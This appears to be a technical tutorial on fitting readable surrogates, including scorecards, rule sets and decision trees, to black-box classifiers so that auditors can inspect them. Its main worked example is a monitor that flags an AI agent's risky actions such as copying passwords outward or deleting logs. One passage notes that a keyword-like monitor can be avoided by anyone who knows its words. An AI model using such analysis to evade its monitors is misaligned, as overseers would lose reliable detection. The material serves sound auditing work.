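# Interpretable approximations of black-box AI classifiers for auditing

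## What a readable approximation is and what an audit needs from it

A readable approximation is a short, simple model built to give nearly the same outputs as an AI classifier whose workings an outsider cannot follow. Auditors read the approximation in place of the classifier to learn roughly what the classifier responds to and where it might go wrong. How much they can conclude depends on how closely the two match and on what the audit is for.

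Take an invented case. A company uses an AI agent for office work, and a second program watches each action the agent takes and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how risky the action looks. At 0.5 or above, the company gets an alarm. A reviewer has to approve this arrangement, and the company gives her the number and nothing else. So she collects a few thousand logged actions with their numbers and searches for a handful of yes/no items that, added up, give much the same results. She ends up with five:

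| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| The action reads a password or access key | 3 |
| It sends data to an outside address | 2 |
| It edits or deletes a log | 2 |
| It falls outside the assigned task | 1 |
| A user approved it | −2 |

Her version raises an alarm at 3 points or more.

The watching program is a *monitor*, a classifier that watches the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and raises alarms. It is also a *black box*, because the reviewer can see its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The reviewer's list is a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to reproduce the outputs of a black box. More specifically, it is a *scoring rule*, because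 it adds weights for a few named inputs and compares the total with a threshold. It is also a *scorecard*, because the weights are small whole numbers that a person can add by hand. When the black box reads text, the items on the list are *attributes*, named properties of the text such as "contains a threat".

Doctors have used cards of this form for a long time. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce one called CHADS2, which estimates stroke risk. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or near-stroke. A panel of experts chose those points, which don't approximate a black box. The reviewer's card has the same form but describes a monitor rather than patients, so it could be a very good description even if the monitor were very bad at spotting risky actions.

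The practice dates to the mid-1990s, when *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) turned neural networks into small decision trees by querying the networks and learning from their outputs. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) applied surrogates to risk scores already in use, including COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts consult on the chance of reoffending. As a test, it also applied a surrogate to a published weapon-possession rule with points of 3, 1 and 1, and the surrogate recovered those points exactly. More recently, *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximated fine-tuned language-model classifiers with rules of 16 variables, which matched an average of 88.8% of the classifiers' decisions across six two-class tasks. However, the variables came from inside the classifiers, and a reviewer who has only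 a score cannot extract them.

### Telling cases apart

*Discrimination* is the ability to separate positive cases, here the harmful actions, from negative ones. To see how to measure it, suppose an investigation has established which of six actions did harm.

| Action | Truth | Monitor | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a password to an outside server | harmful | 0.92 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Deletes a log during an unrelated task | harmful | 0.81 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
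| Uploads a customer file | harmful | 0.40 | 2 |
| Reads a test password that the task requires | harmless | 0.55 | 3 |
| Emails a supplier on a side matter, with approval | harmless | 0.30 | 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 |
| Opens a calendar | harmless | 0.10 | 0 |

At the company's threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags two of the three harmful actions, so its *detection rate* is two thirds. It also flags one of the three harmless ones, the test password, so its *false-alarm rate* is one third. A threshold and the two rates it produces make up an *operating point*. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false alarm without lowering the detection rate.

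The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called the C statistic in medical papers) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on any one threshold. Three harmful and three harmless actions make nine pairs. The monitor scores the harmful action higher in every pair except the customer file and the test password, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5. The scorecard orders seven pairs correctly, gets one wrong, and ties on the deleted log and the test password at 3 points each, so its AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. The *discrimination loss* is the difference between the two, about 0.06.

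Scorecards with few possible totals produce many ties. The AUC formula in Ustun and Rudin's paper gives ties no credit, so by that formula the same scorecard would have an AUC of 7/9, or 0.78. A reviewer comparing two published AUCs should check how ties were counted in each.

Discrimination loss can also mean the drop in detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and on these six actions it looks much worse by that measure. If the company accepts no false alarms, the monitor with a threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three harmful actions. The scorecard's threshold has to rise to 4 points to avoid flagging the test password, and it then catches only one. Yet at the thresholds in use, 0.5 and 3 points, the monitor and the scorecard flag the same three actions. Whether the loss matters depends on the *margin*, the largest loss the reviewer will tolerate, which she should set before seeing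 any results.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The scorecard agrees with the monitor on all six actions, and both are wrong on two of them, missing the customer file and flagging the test password. The scorecard's *fidelity*, how closely its outputs match those of the black box, is six out of six. Its *accuracy*, how closely its outputs match the truth, is four out of six. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers compute both with the same statistics and change only what they compare the outputs with, which is probably one reason people confuse the two.

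| | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **High fidelity** | The black box is mostly right and the surrogate follows it | The surrogate copies the black box's mistakes: a good description of a bad model |
| **Low fidelity** | The surrogate is right more often than the model it should describe: perhaps a useful classifier, but a poor description | The surrogate describes neither the black box nor the world |

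Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, shows why a surrogate cannot in general maximise both fidelity to the black box and accuracy. When the black box gets a case wrong, a surrogate that copies the error loses accuracy, and one that corrects it loses fidelity. At 100% fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy has to equal the black box's. Zhou also notes that many researchers had found extracted rules to generalise better than the networks they came from. He argues that this is not a success for someone trying to understand the network, because such rules "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

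In a two-class problem, whenever the surrogate disagrees with the black box, it either corrects an error or spoils a right answer. Fidelity is therefore 1 minus the combined share of cases corrected and spoiled, while the surrogate's accuracy is the black box's accuracy plus the corrected share minus the spoiled share. One of Craven and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. Their network was right on 90.6% of test cases and the surrogate tree on 87.6%, with a fidelity of 85.7%, so the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. These figures imply that the tree corrected the network on just under 6% of cases and spoiled a right answer on just under 9%.

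A surrogate can have high fidelity simply because it and the black box are both accurate. If each is right on 95% of cases, they must agree on at least 90%, even if they work in completely different ways. Gao and colleagues' results seem to show this effect. Their source classifiers were right on 85.5% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the task. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's outputs, mean fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%. Overall fidelity therefore hardly distinguished the rule that imitated the classifier from the one that had learned the task. Fidelity on the cases the classifier got wrong is more informative. The imitating rule matched only 66.2% of the classifier's decisions on those cases, and the refitted rule matched 63.7%. A reviewer who receives a single fidelity number for an accurate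 black box should also ask for its fidelity on the black box's mistakes.

### The whole model or one decision

A *global* surrogate describes the whole model. Other methods explain one decision at a time by fitting a simple model only to similar cases, which is easier. According to *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), a linear model would struggle to approximate a complex black box everywhere but can reach high fidelity in the right region without growing more complex. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists a measure of this local fidelity, which researchers compute within a neighbourhood of the case that they sometimes fill with synthetic examples. A fidelity of 98% in that neighbourhood doesn't show how closely the simple model matches the black box elsewhere.

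Global surrogates can misstate how a model behaves in particular situations because they average across them. Suppose the monitor treats password reads as slightly suspicious during maintenance work and highly suspicious at all other times. A card with one entry for password reads might assign them 3 points, which is too many during maintenance and too few otherwise. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this as smoothing away distinct regimes, and recommends that analysts flag the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. The global surrogate is still the one that matters for an audit of the model, because whoever approves a monitor has to judge all of its behavior, and explanations of individual decisions don't show that.

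### Four purposes, four kinds of match

An auditor may want to describe what the black box typically does, look for faults in it, justify individual decisions, or replace it. A surrogate can be close enough to the black box for one of these purposes and useless for another.

Description is the least demanding purpose. It needs good average fidelity on cases like those the black box meets in use, and it needs brevity, which tends to reduce fidelity. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict how stroke patients fare, using only queries to the models. The surrogates matched the models' risk scores with a mean R² of 0.976 (1 would be a perfect match) but had a median of 128 terms. An analyst's version with 42 terms reached 0.959. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not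 take in the longer ones at a glance, but 42 terms is also too many for that. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. For a description, giving up some fidelity to get down to five or ten items seems reasonable, as long as the errors are not concentrated in one kind of case. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which fits this purpose well.

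Average fidelity is nearly useless for finding faults, because a serious fault can affect very few cases. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 of their models. In one, they reversed the effect of unconsciousness, so that unconscious patients looked safer than alert ones. This changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but it shifted those patients' predicted odds of a bad outcome by a factor of roughly 47. A surrogate that missed the flaw could still agree with the model on 99% of patients. An auditor needs the surrogate to match the model closely in the cases where a fault would do damage.

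False leads do little harm when an auditor is looking for faults and can test each suspicion on the black box. Liu and Yang's auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures were real effects too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that the check could not find in the model at all. This failure rate is tolerable when a check takes one more query. It would be much less tolerable in the setting Tan and colleagues assumed, where the auditor has a file of past scores and cannot request new ones.

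Explaining a single decision requires far more from an approximation. Rudin objects that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell a given person whether their explanation is one of the wrong ones. Even a correct match may rest on the wrong inputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so a surrogate could predict a reoffending score quite well from race although the score never uses it, and a defendant would then hear a false reason for a correctly predicted score. This mistake is easy to make with scorecards because they break each total into points, but the breakdown explains the card's total and may have little to do with how the black box reached its own. In its guidance *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB, which regulates consumer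 finance in the US, told lenders that their reasons for refusing credit must be accurate and specific, however opaque the technology. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate models and that lenders who rely on them must still be able to validate their accuracy, a standard that high average fidelity alone does not meet.

If the scorecard is meant to replace the monitor, which Rudin would prefer for high-stakes decisions generally, Zhou advises dropping fidelity from the assessment and judging the rule on accuracy. Copying the old model's mistakes has no value once the old model is gone. The exception is a replacement that must leave every existing decision unchanged, perhaps because other systems depend on them. Agreement on a sample cannot establish that, since the two models may disagree on the next case. Such a replacement needs a guarantee that its behaviour is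 the same, as with the methods Vidal and Ferry (2026) survey in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, which compress a model without altering its behaviour. The reviewer cannot obtain that guarantee from her five items and a file of scores.

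## Fitting a scoring rule to a black box

The reviewer could choose the points on her card by guessing, seeing which actions the card gets wrong, and adjusting. With five items, that might work. Fitting is a systematic version of this, in which a program searches for the points that bring the card's outputs as close as possible to the monitor's. Published software handles the search fairly well, so a bad card is more likely to come from the cases used for fitting or from what the builder did afterwards.

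For now, we assume that the items are already filled in for every case, in a table with one column per item and one for the monitor's score.

### Cases and scores

The cases should come from the black box's actual use. For the office agent, that means logged actions drawn at random from a period long enough to include some unusual weeks. But if one action in 200 reads a password, a random sample of 3,000 actions contains about 15 password reads, too few to give that rare item a stable weight. The reviewer can instead draw password reads at ten times their natural rate and count each one as a tenth of a case in the fit. The card then still describes ordinary use, but the password weight is estimated from roughly 150 actions.

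She sends each action to the monitor and records its score. If the company doesn't allow queries, she takes the scores from its logs instead. If she can query the monitor, she should send about fifty of the actions twice. If the same action gets different scores, the monitor is partly random and no card can match it exactly. She should also record the monitor's version, because a card fitted to a mix of scores from two versions may not match either one.

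She should keep the score, not just whether it triggered an alarm. In the earlier example, the scores 0.92, 0.81 and 0.55 all become "alarm", so a card fitted to alarms can't reflect that the classifier scored copying a password to an outside server much higher than reading a test password. A card fitted to alarms also depends on the current threshold. If the company changes the threshold, she has to fit the card again, whereas a card fitted to scores only needs a new cut-off.

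Labels also cause a problem when some set of weights reproduces all of them. The standard fitting method can then always improve the fit by scaling up the weights, so their size depends on whatever cap the builder imposed and not on the monitor. This happens more easily with a monitor's labels than with real outcomes, which usually contain some noise.

When a black box returns only labels, it probably makes more sense to minimise the number of disagreements directly. Ustun and Rudin note that scoring rules fitted to minimise wrong labels do well at the one operating point they target, but give no probabilities and won't necessarily have a high AUROC.

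Before fitting anything, the reviewer splits the cases into three sets. Of 3,000 cases, she might use 1,800 for fitting and 600 for choosing between candidate cards, and leave the other 600 untouched until the final test. Related cases should stay in the same set. If the agent made forty nearly identical uploads in one session, a random split would probably spread them across the sets, and the card would seem more accurate on the test cases than it would be on new work. Splitting by session or by week avoids this.

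### Choosing a form

A scorecard is one kind of readable surrogate, and which kind to use depends mostly on how the black box behaves and what it outputs.

| Form | How a person reads it | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Add the points and compare with the threshold | The black box gives scores, and each item has much the same effect in most situations |
| Rule list | Go down the list and stop at the first rule that applies | A few conditions settle most cases |
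| Decision set | Find the rule whose conditions hold, in any order | Only labels are available, or the black box behaves differently in different groups |
| Decision tree | Answer one question at a time | Items interact, and the black box accepts plenty of queries |
| Additive model | Read a value off one curve per input and add them up | The inputs are measurements, such as age or file size |

For most monitors that return a score, the scorecard seems the sensible first choice. It is short, and if it fits badly in one kind of case, the reviewer knows where to look for an interaction.

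### What the search minimises

A card's total can be any whole number, while the monitor's score lies between 0 and 1, so the fit needs a way to convert one into the other. The usual choice is the logistic function. If t is the card's total, including a fixed starting value called the intercept, the card's score is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The reviewer's card sets the alarm at 3 points or more, which corresponds to an intercept of −3.

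If s is the monitor's score for the same case, the loss for that case is

−[s · ln q + (1 − s) · ln(1 − q)]

This loss is smallest when q equals s. For a monitor score of 0.92, the loss is 0.28 if the card also gives 0.92, 0.33 if it gives 0.80, and 1.14 if it gives 0.30, so a large miss adds far more to the loss than a small one. The task is to choose the points and intercept that minimize the average loss. At most five items (or some other number) may have nonzero points, and each item's points must be a whole number from −5 to 5.

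Without those limits, this is ordinary logistic regression, which a laptop can solve almost instantly. The limits make the card readable but the search hard. With 40 candidate items, there are 658,008 ways to pick five, and each choice allows 100,000 combinations of non-zero points, giving about 66 billion possible cards before counting different intercepts.

Programs that fit scorecards generally take yes/no labels, because they are designed to predict outcomes rather than imitate other models. The builder can work around this by entering a case with a score of 0.9 as ten copies, nine labelled "alarm" and one labelled "no alarm". The ten losses then add up to ten times the loss above. If the black box gives a number that isn't a probability, such as a rating from 1 to 10, she first has to rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

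### Exact search: RiskSLIM

Ustun and Rudin's program, RiskSLIM, searches for the best card under these limits and can prove that the card it finds is the best. The proof depends on the average loss being bowl-shaped when plotted against the weights. A flat sheet that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else. Many such sheets together form a rough bowl of flat pieces that never rises above the real one.

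The basic cutting-plane algorithm approximates the loss from below with flat pieces. It finds the whole-number scorecard where this approximation is lowest, computes that card's true loss from the data, adds a flat piece that touches the true loss there, and repeats. The lowest true loss found so far is an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss, and the minimum of the approximation is a lower bound. When the two bounds meet, no card that satisfies the constraints fits the data better than the best one found.

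This basic method tends to get stuck because each round must exactly solve a whole-number problem that grows harder with each sheet. On an artificial problem with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, it stalled at round 86 and still had a poor card after six hours. RiskSLIM avoids this by running a single search. It divides the possible weights into regions, discards any region whose lower limit is already worse than the best card found so far, and adds a sheet only when it finds a whole-number solution. On the same problem, a plain version of RiskSLIM found a card within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and the optimum itself in just under four hours. The finished program adds several shortcuts, including one that Ustun and Rudin call polishing, which changes one item's points at a time until no single change lowers the loss.

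The proof helps an auditor interpret a bad fit. If the best five-item card found matches the monitor badly, a reviewer without a proof can't tell whether the search failed or no five-item card could do better. If she has a proof, she knows that the limits or the list of candidate items are the problem, and can allow more items or look for something the monitor responds to that isn't on the list. An incomplete proof still helps, because the remaining gap caps how much improvement is left. With five items and 20 minutes per run, RiskSLIM closed the gap completely on two of six public datasets, but a gap of 27.8% remained on a set of spam emails.

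RiskSLIM also accepts extra conditions, such as using at most one of two overlapping items or giving similar results to two groups of people. These can be useful when the card will make decisions, but in a surrogate they can hide what the auditor needs to see. Suppose the builder requires that reading a password never lowers the total, because a monitor should behave that way. If the monitor has the effect backwards, as in the flawed stroke models that Liu and Yang built, the card can't show it. Similarly, requiring the card to treat two groups alike would conceal unequal treatment by the black box. Conditions on length and overlap are fine in a surrogate, but conditions on how the black box should behave don't belong there.

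### Faster search: FasterRisk

RiskSLIM slows down when there are many inputs, especially when they overlap. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) limited it to 15 minutes per card. On a credit dataset, it ran out of time for any card longer than one item, and on COMPAS data for any card longer than two. Their own program usually finishes within minutes but, unlike RiskSLIM, does not prove that its cards are optimal.

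The method first builds a short model with decimal weights, ignoring the requirement that weights be whole numbers. It tries each item alone and keeps the ten best one-item models. It then adds one more item to each, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to the size limit. Keeping ten models instead of one gives some protection against an early choice that turns out badly.

Next it looks for alternatives by swapping one item in the best model for another. It keeps any new model whose loss is no more than 30% above the best. On a dataset of breast biopsies, one of its cards subtracted 2 points for an oval shape, and another replaced that item with 1 point for being 45 or older. Their AUROCs on test cases were 0.853 and 0.859. For a surrogate, such a pool is a warning that several different cards may match the black box about equally well.

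The last step turns the decimal weights into points. The program multiplies all the weights by a common factor before rounding them, which builders can also do by hand. It tries 20 factors. The smallest is normally 1, and the largest is the one that raises the biggest weight to 5. For each factor, the program rounds one weight at a time, choosing the next weight and the rounding direction to keep the loss low. It then uses the factor that gives the lowest loss.

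Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much this rounding can increase the loss. Each weight contributes to this limit in proportion to u(1 − u), where u is its fractional part, so the contribution rises from zero for a whole-number weight to its maximum for a weight halfway between two whole numbers.

FasterRisk is probably the better tool for a first look at a black box. RiskSLIM makes sense when a scorecard fits badly and the builder needs to know whether a better one exists.

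### Rounding one card by hand

Suppose an ordinary logistic fit to a monitor's scores gives the coefficients below for four yes/no items. The builder doubles them and rounds.

| | Coefficient | Doubled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 2 |
| Item 2 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 3 |
| Item 3 | −0.48 | −0.96 | −1 |
| Item 4 | 2.10 | 4.20 | 4 |
| Intercept | −2.60 | −5.20 | −5 |

Rounding without doubling would have given 1, 1, 0 and 2. Item 3 would have disappeared, and items 1 and 2 would have counted equally. In a worse case, Ustun and Rudin rounded a logistic model of which customers respond to a bank's marketing calls, and every weight went to zero, so the card gave everyone the same score. Penalizing the total size of the weights, the most common way to reduce a model to a few items, makes this more likely because it shrinks the weights that remain.

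Even with doubling, rounding can erase the difference between two cases' scores. Before rounding, a case with items 3 and 4 scores −0.48 + 2.10 = 1.62, so it ranks above a case with item 2 alone, which scores 1.35. On the card, the first case gets −1 + 4 = 3 points and the second also gets 3, so they tie.

Four items allow 16 combinations, few enough to check them all. The original coefficients give each combination a different score, while the card gives only 11 different totals, with five tied pairs. The card never reverses the original order, but it can't rank the two combinations in a tied pair. How much the ties matter depends on how often those combinations occur.

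The threshold needs more care than the ties. Before rounding, a combination needs coefficients that add up to at least 2.60 to score 0.5 or more, and five of the 16 combinations do. On the card, 0.5 corresponds to 5 points, which seven combinations reach. One of the two extra combinations, items 1 and 2 together, scored only 0.42 before rounding. It reaches 5 points because the intercept was rounded from −5.20 to −5, which raised every total slightly. Moving the threshold to 6 points restores the original five exactly. A builder who rounds a card and keeps the old threshold can therefore introduce false alarms unrelated to the choice of items.

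The builder also has to undo the doubling when converting points to a probability. A total of 3 points gives (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, which corresponds to a score of 0.27, close to the two tied cases' original scores of 0.27 and 0.22. Without the halving, the same total gives 0.12. Ustun and Rudin show that this mistake is easy to miss if one checks only the AUC. On data about rearrest after prison, scaling up and rounding without scaling back gave an AUC of 0.692, against 0.699 for RiskSLIM, but the risk estimates were off by an average of 24 percentage points instead of 2.4.

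A factor larger than two works better for this card. The largest that keeps every item within 5 points is 5 / 2.10, or about 2.38, which gives 2, 3, −1 and 5 points with an intercept of −6. The two tied cases now get 4 and 3 points, in the right order, and only four ties remain among the 16 combinations. The builder then has to divide by 2.38 to get a probability, but readers can use a printed table of totals and scores instead.

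### Rules with conditions

The builder of a scorecard can handle a case like password reads during maintenance by adding a combined item such as "reads a password outside maintenance", but only if she already suspects that the monitor treats password reads during maintenance differently. Rule-based surrogates can find such conditions automatically.

Vidal and Ferry distinguish rule lists, which a reader works through in order, from rule sets, which have no order. Lists are harder to read than they look because each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched. CORELS, a program for fitting lists, finds the best ordering of a fixed collection of candidate rules. It can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a small number of inputs, because the number of possible rules grows quickly as inputs are added.

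*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) introduces BETA, a method designed specifically to imitate black boxes. It produces unordered rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, and inner rules describe how the black box classifies cases in that group. In one example, BETA approximates a neural network that diagnoses depression. For men under 50, one inner rule predicts "healthy" for those with past depression but no insomnia or melancholy.

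BETA first lists combinations of conditions that occur often in the data. From these it assembles rules so as to maximise a weighted sum of five things:

- few disagreements with the black box's labels;
- many cases covered by at least one rule;
- few cases covered by more than one;
- few conditions in total;
- little repetition of the same inputs in the outer and inner conditions.

The user sets limits on the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of a condition. The search starts with the single best rule, then adds, removes or swaps rules as long as this improves the sum by enough.

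Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result reaches about a fifth of the best possible value, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. They keep every part of the sum positive by counting disagreement as a very large constant minus the number of disagreements, and they treat overlap and length the same way. A surrogate with no rules has no disagreements and no overlap, so its score is already nearly the whole sum unless coverage has an enormous weight. A reviewer should rely on the measured fidelity instead of the guarantee.

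She should also ask how many cases the rules cover, because the disagreement count in BETA includes only cases that some rule applies to. All other cases get a default label, the one the black box gives them most often. A surrogate could have very accurate rules and still leave half of its cases to the default.

The follow-up method, MUSE, keeps the same objective but lets the user choose the groups. In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), a doctor who wants to know how the depression model treats people who smoke or exercise can restrict the outer conditions to those two inputs. The program then finds the inner rules for each group. For the office monitor, a reviewer could choose maintenance work and everything else as the groups and see whether the rules for password reads differ. Both methods fit labels rather than scores,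 so their rules describe the black box only at its current threshold.

Another way to get different rules for different cases is to start from simple models that each explain one decision. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) generate hundreds of these models, then pick a small subset, adding at each step the one that most reduces the average loss against the black box's outputs. They report that as few as five can be enough for many problems. But their loss for each case uses whichever model in the subset comes closest to the black box's output, so a reader who doesn't already know that output needs another way to decide which model applies, which BETA's outer conditions provide.

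### Trees that ask for more data

A decision tree takes each case through a series of yes/no questions to a prediction. CART, the standard method, picks the question that best separates the outputs, divides the cases by the answer, and repeats the process on each part. Each division leaves fewer cases for choosing the next question. If the reviewer starts with 1,800 cases and every question divides them evenly, each branch has about 56 left after five questions. With so few cases, another sample would probably have produced different questions at that depth.

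With ordinary data, the only remedy is to collect more, but with a black box, the builder can generate new cases that belong in the thin branch and get the black box's outputs for them. Craven and Shavlik's tree-building method, TREPAN, also queried the black box. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) choose new cases actively so that the tree doesn't overfit. They tried this on a model of diabetes risk and on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. In the shorter *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), they prove that, under mild assumptions, as the number of generated cases grows, the result converges to the exact greedy tree, which is the tree the standard procedure would build with unlimited data.

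The exact greedy tree isn't the best possible tree, because the procedure chooses each question without looking ahead to the next. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which trees optimised as a whole were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than greedy trees. Extra queries remove the error from small samples, but not the error from choosing one question at a time. If the generated cases don't resemble real ones, the builder gets a very stable tree that describes how the black box handles unrealistic cases.

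### Curves for measurements

A single yes/no item discards most of the information in a numeric input. For example, "The file is larger than 10 MB" gives an 11 MB file and an 11 GB file the same score. An additive model instead gives each input its own curve, and the reader looks up each input's value on its curve and adds the results. Vidal and Ferry describe scoring systems as the special case in which the curves are thresholds with small whole-number weights. Neither scoring systems nor additive models allow one input to change the effect of another.

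A program can fit the curves by adjusting them one at a time, shaping each to reduce the error left by the others, and repeating until the curves barely change. A simpler option, using the tools above, is to cut an amount at several values and make each cut a separate item. One of Liu and colleagues' breast-biopsy cards does this with age, giving 1 point for being at least 45 and another 3 for being at least 60. A patient of 40 gets 0 points for age, one of 50 gets 1, and one of 65 gets 4, so the points follow a curve with two steps.

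Curves are good at showing thresholds inside the black box. If the monitor's scores jump for files above 25 MB, the curve for file size jumps there too, while a card with a single cut at 10 MB doesn't show the jump. However, five curves need a page of plots, while a reader can remember a card with five items.

### Simplifying, freezing and testing

The builder has to choose the card's length, because neither search program does. The simplest approach is to fit one card for each length from one item to ten and compute each card's loss on the 600 cases set aside for choosing. The loss usually drops quickly and then levels off. It is reasonable to choose the shortest card near the point where the loss levels off, unless longer cards capture something that matters to the audit, such as a rare but dangerous kind of action. The builder then looks for harmless ways to simplify the card, such as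 dividing out a factor common to all the points and adjusting the threshold to match.

She also uses these 600 cases to pick the threshold. If the card should imitate the monitor's alarms, she picks the threshold at which the card and the monitor agree most often. This may differ from the threshold the formula gives because of the rounding effect above.

After that the card has to stay fixed. The builder writes down the points, the threshold, the conversion to probabilities, the exact definition of every item and what to do when an item is missing. For "sends data to an outside address", she has to decide whether a contractor's address counts as outside, and it is very tempting to put that off until she is looking at the cases the card got wrong. She opens the last 600 cases only after writing all this down, and she compares the card with the monitor once. If she changes the card because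 of the result, those cases become part of the fitting and she needs new ones for the test.

### Common errors and their symptoms

Builders who generate their own cases often fill in each item independently. For the office monitor, this produces single actions that open a calendar, read a password and delete a log. The monitor scores these too, so some of the card's few points go to matching scores that will never matter. A card with this problem matches the monitor well on generated cases but clearly worse on logged ones. It is safer to start from a real action, change one item, and discard any combination that someone who knows the system considers impossible. However the cases are generated, the audit's fidelity figure should come from real ones.

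Overlapping inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the candidates include "sends data to an outside address" and "opens a network connection", which nearly always occur together. The fit gives 2 points to the first and none to the second on one sample, does the opposite on another, and gives 1 point to each on a third. The totals hardly change, so the fidelity looks fine every time, but any one card would mislead a reader about which of the two the monitor responds to. Refitting on a dozen or so random samples exposes this quickly. A slow search can be another sign, as Ustun and Rudin found that redundant inputs create several equally good solutions, which RiskSLIM has to work through. The builder can allow only one of the two items on the card, as long as she notes beside it that the other would have served equally well.

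Tuning on the test cases is the hardest error to see from outside. Suppose a builder tries 30 cards that each truly agree with the monitor 90% of the time, and reports the one that does best on the 600 test cases. Luck alone could make that card look up to about 2.5 percentage points better than it is, though less if the cards resemble one another. Ustun and Rudin warn of the same problem in cross-validation, in which a program repeatedly fits on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth. If the results also decide the settings of the final model, they overstate how well it will do. Their remedy is to repeat the choice of settings separately inside each of the five fits.

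If a reviewer has access to the black box, a simpler remedy is to collect new cases and score them with a few hundred queries to it. If fidelity on those cases is clearly lower than the figure in the submission, tuning is the likely reason, although a new version of the monitor or a change in the agent's work could produce the same drop.

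## Approximating classifiers and monitors that read text

So far, the data has come with a column for each item on the card, but text has no such columns. If the company's monitor reads the agent's emails, the reviewer starts with a few thousand emails and a score for each. Before she can assign points, she has to choose attributes, such as "asks for a password", and an attribute reader has to record which of them each email has. The attribute reader can be a word search, a person, a language model or the inner workings of the monitor itself.

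A surrogate for text can therefore fail because the points are wrong or because the attribute reader filled in the columns wrongly. The fitting program can't detect the second problem because it fits the points to the table as given, and the card looks just as clear when the columns are wrong.

Gao and colleagues, who built J-Miner, tried literal words and internal readings on the same classifiers. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the attributes for a different task, so their figure below isn't directly comparable with the other two.

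| Inputs | What the auditor needs | Decisions matched, on average | Can a person check a reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal words | The texts and the black box's outputs | 71.7% with 16 words (Gao and colleagues) | Yes, with a text search |
| Attributes judged by a language model | The same, plus a language model | About 82% with 87 attributes (Cao and colleagues) | Yes, by reading the text, though people may disagree |
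| Readings from the classifier's internal activations | The classifier itself, with its weights | 88.8% with 16 readings (Gao and colleagues) | Hardly ever |

### Literal words

Words are the obvious starting point, since anyone can check whether an email contains "password". Gao and colleagues built their word rules from the words that occurred in at least 3% of the texts. They ranked these words by how much more often each appeared in one of the classifier's two classes than in the other, and fitted weights to the top 16. This worked well for spam text messages, where the rule matched 92.3% of the classifier's decisions. For toxic comments it matched only 61.0%, compared with 57.2% for giving every comment the classifier's more common label.

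The toxicity result probably understates how well word lists can work. To qualify, a word had to appear in at least 72 of the 2,400 comments used in the fit, and few individual insults are that common. A builder could instead combine a hundred insults into one item, "contains a word from this list", which a text search can still check. Any such list would still miss comments that insult someone in ordinary words.

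Fitting a word rule first makes sense even if the reviewer expects it to fail. If a rule using only five words reproduces most of the monitor's alarms, the monitor may be little more than a keyword filter, and anyone who knows the words can avoid them.

### Readings from inside the classifier

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). J-Miner translates these activations into vocabulary words and uses the words as variables.

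The translation needs some preparation. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 passages of general text through each classifier and measured how, on average, a small change in the activations at a given layer changes the activations at the last layer. That average is a matrix J. If h is the list of activations for one token at that layer, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are

r = U · Norm(J h)

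Norm and U are the model's own rescaling and final conversion, which it uses to turn its last layer into words. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words for each token at each layer in the second half of the network. If "cash" is among the top three anywhere in a message, the message has the variable "cash", which counts once even if "cash" is in the top three several times.

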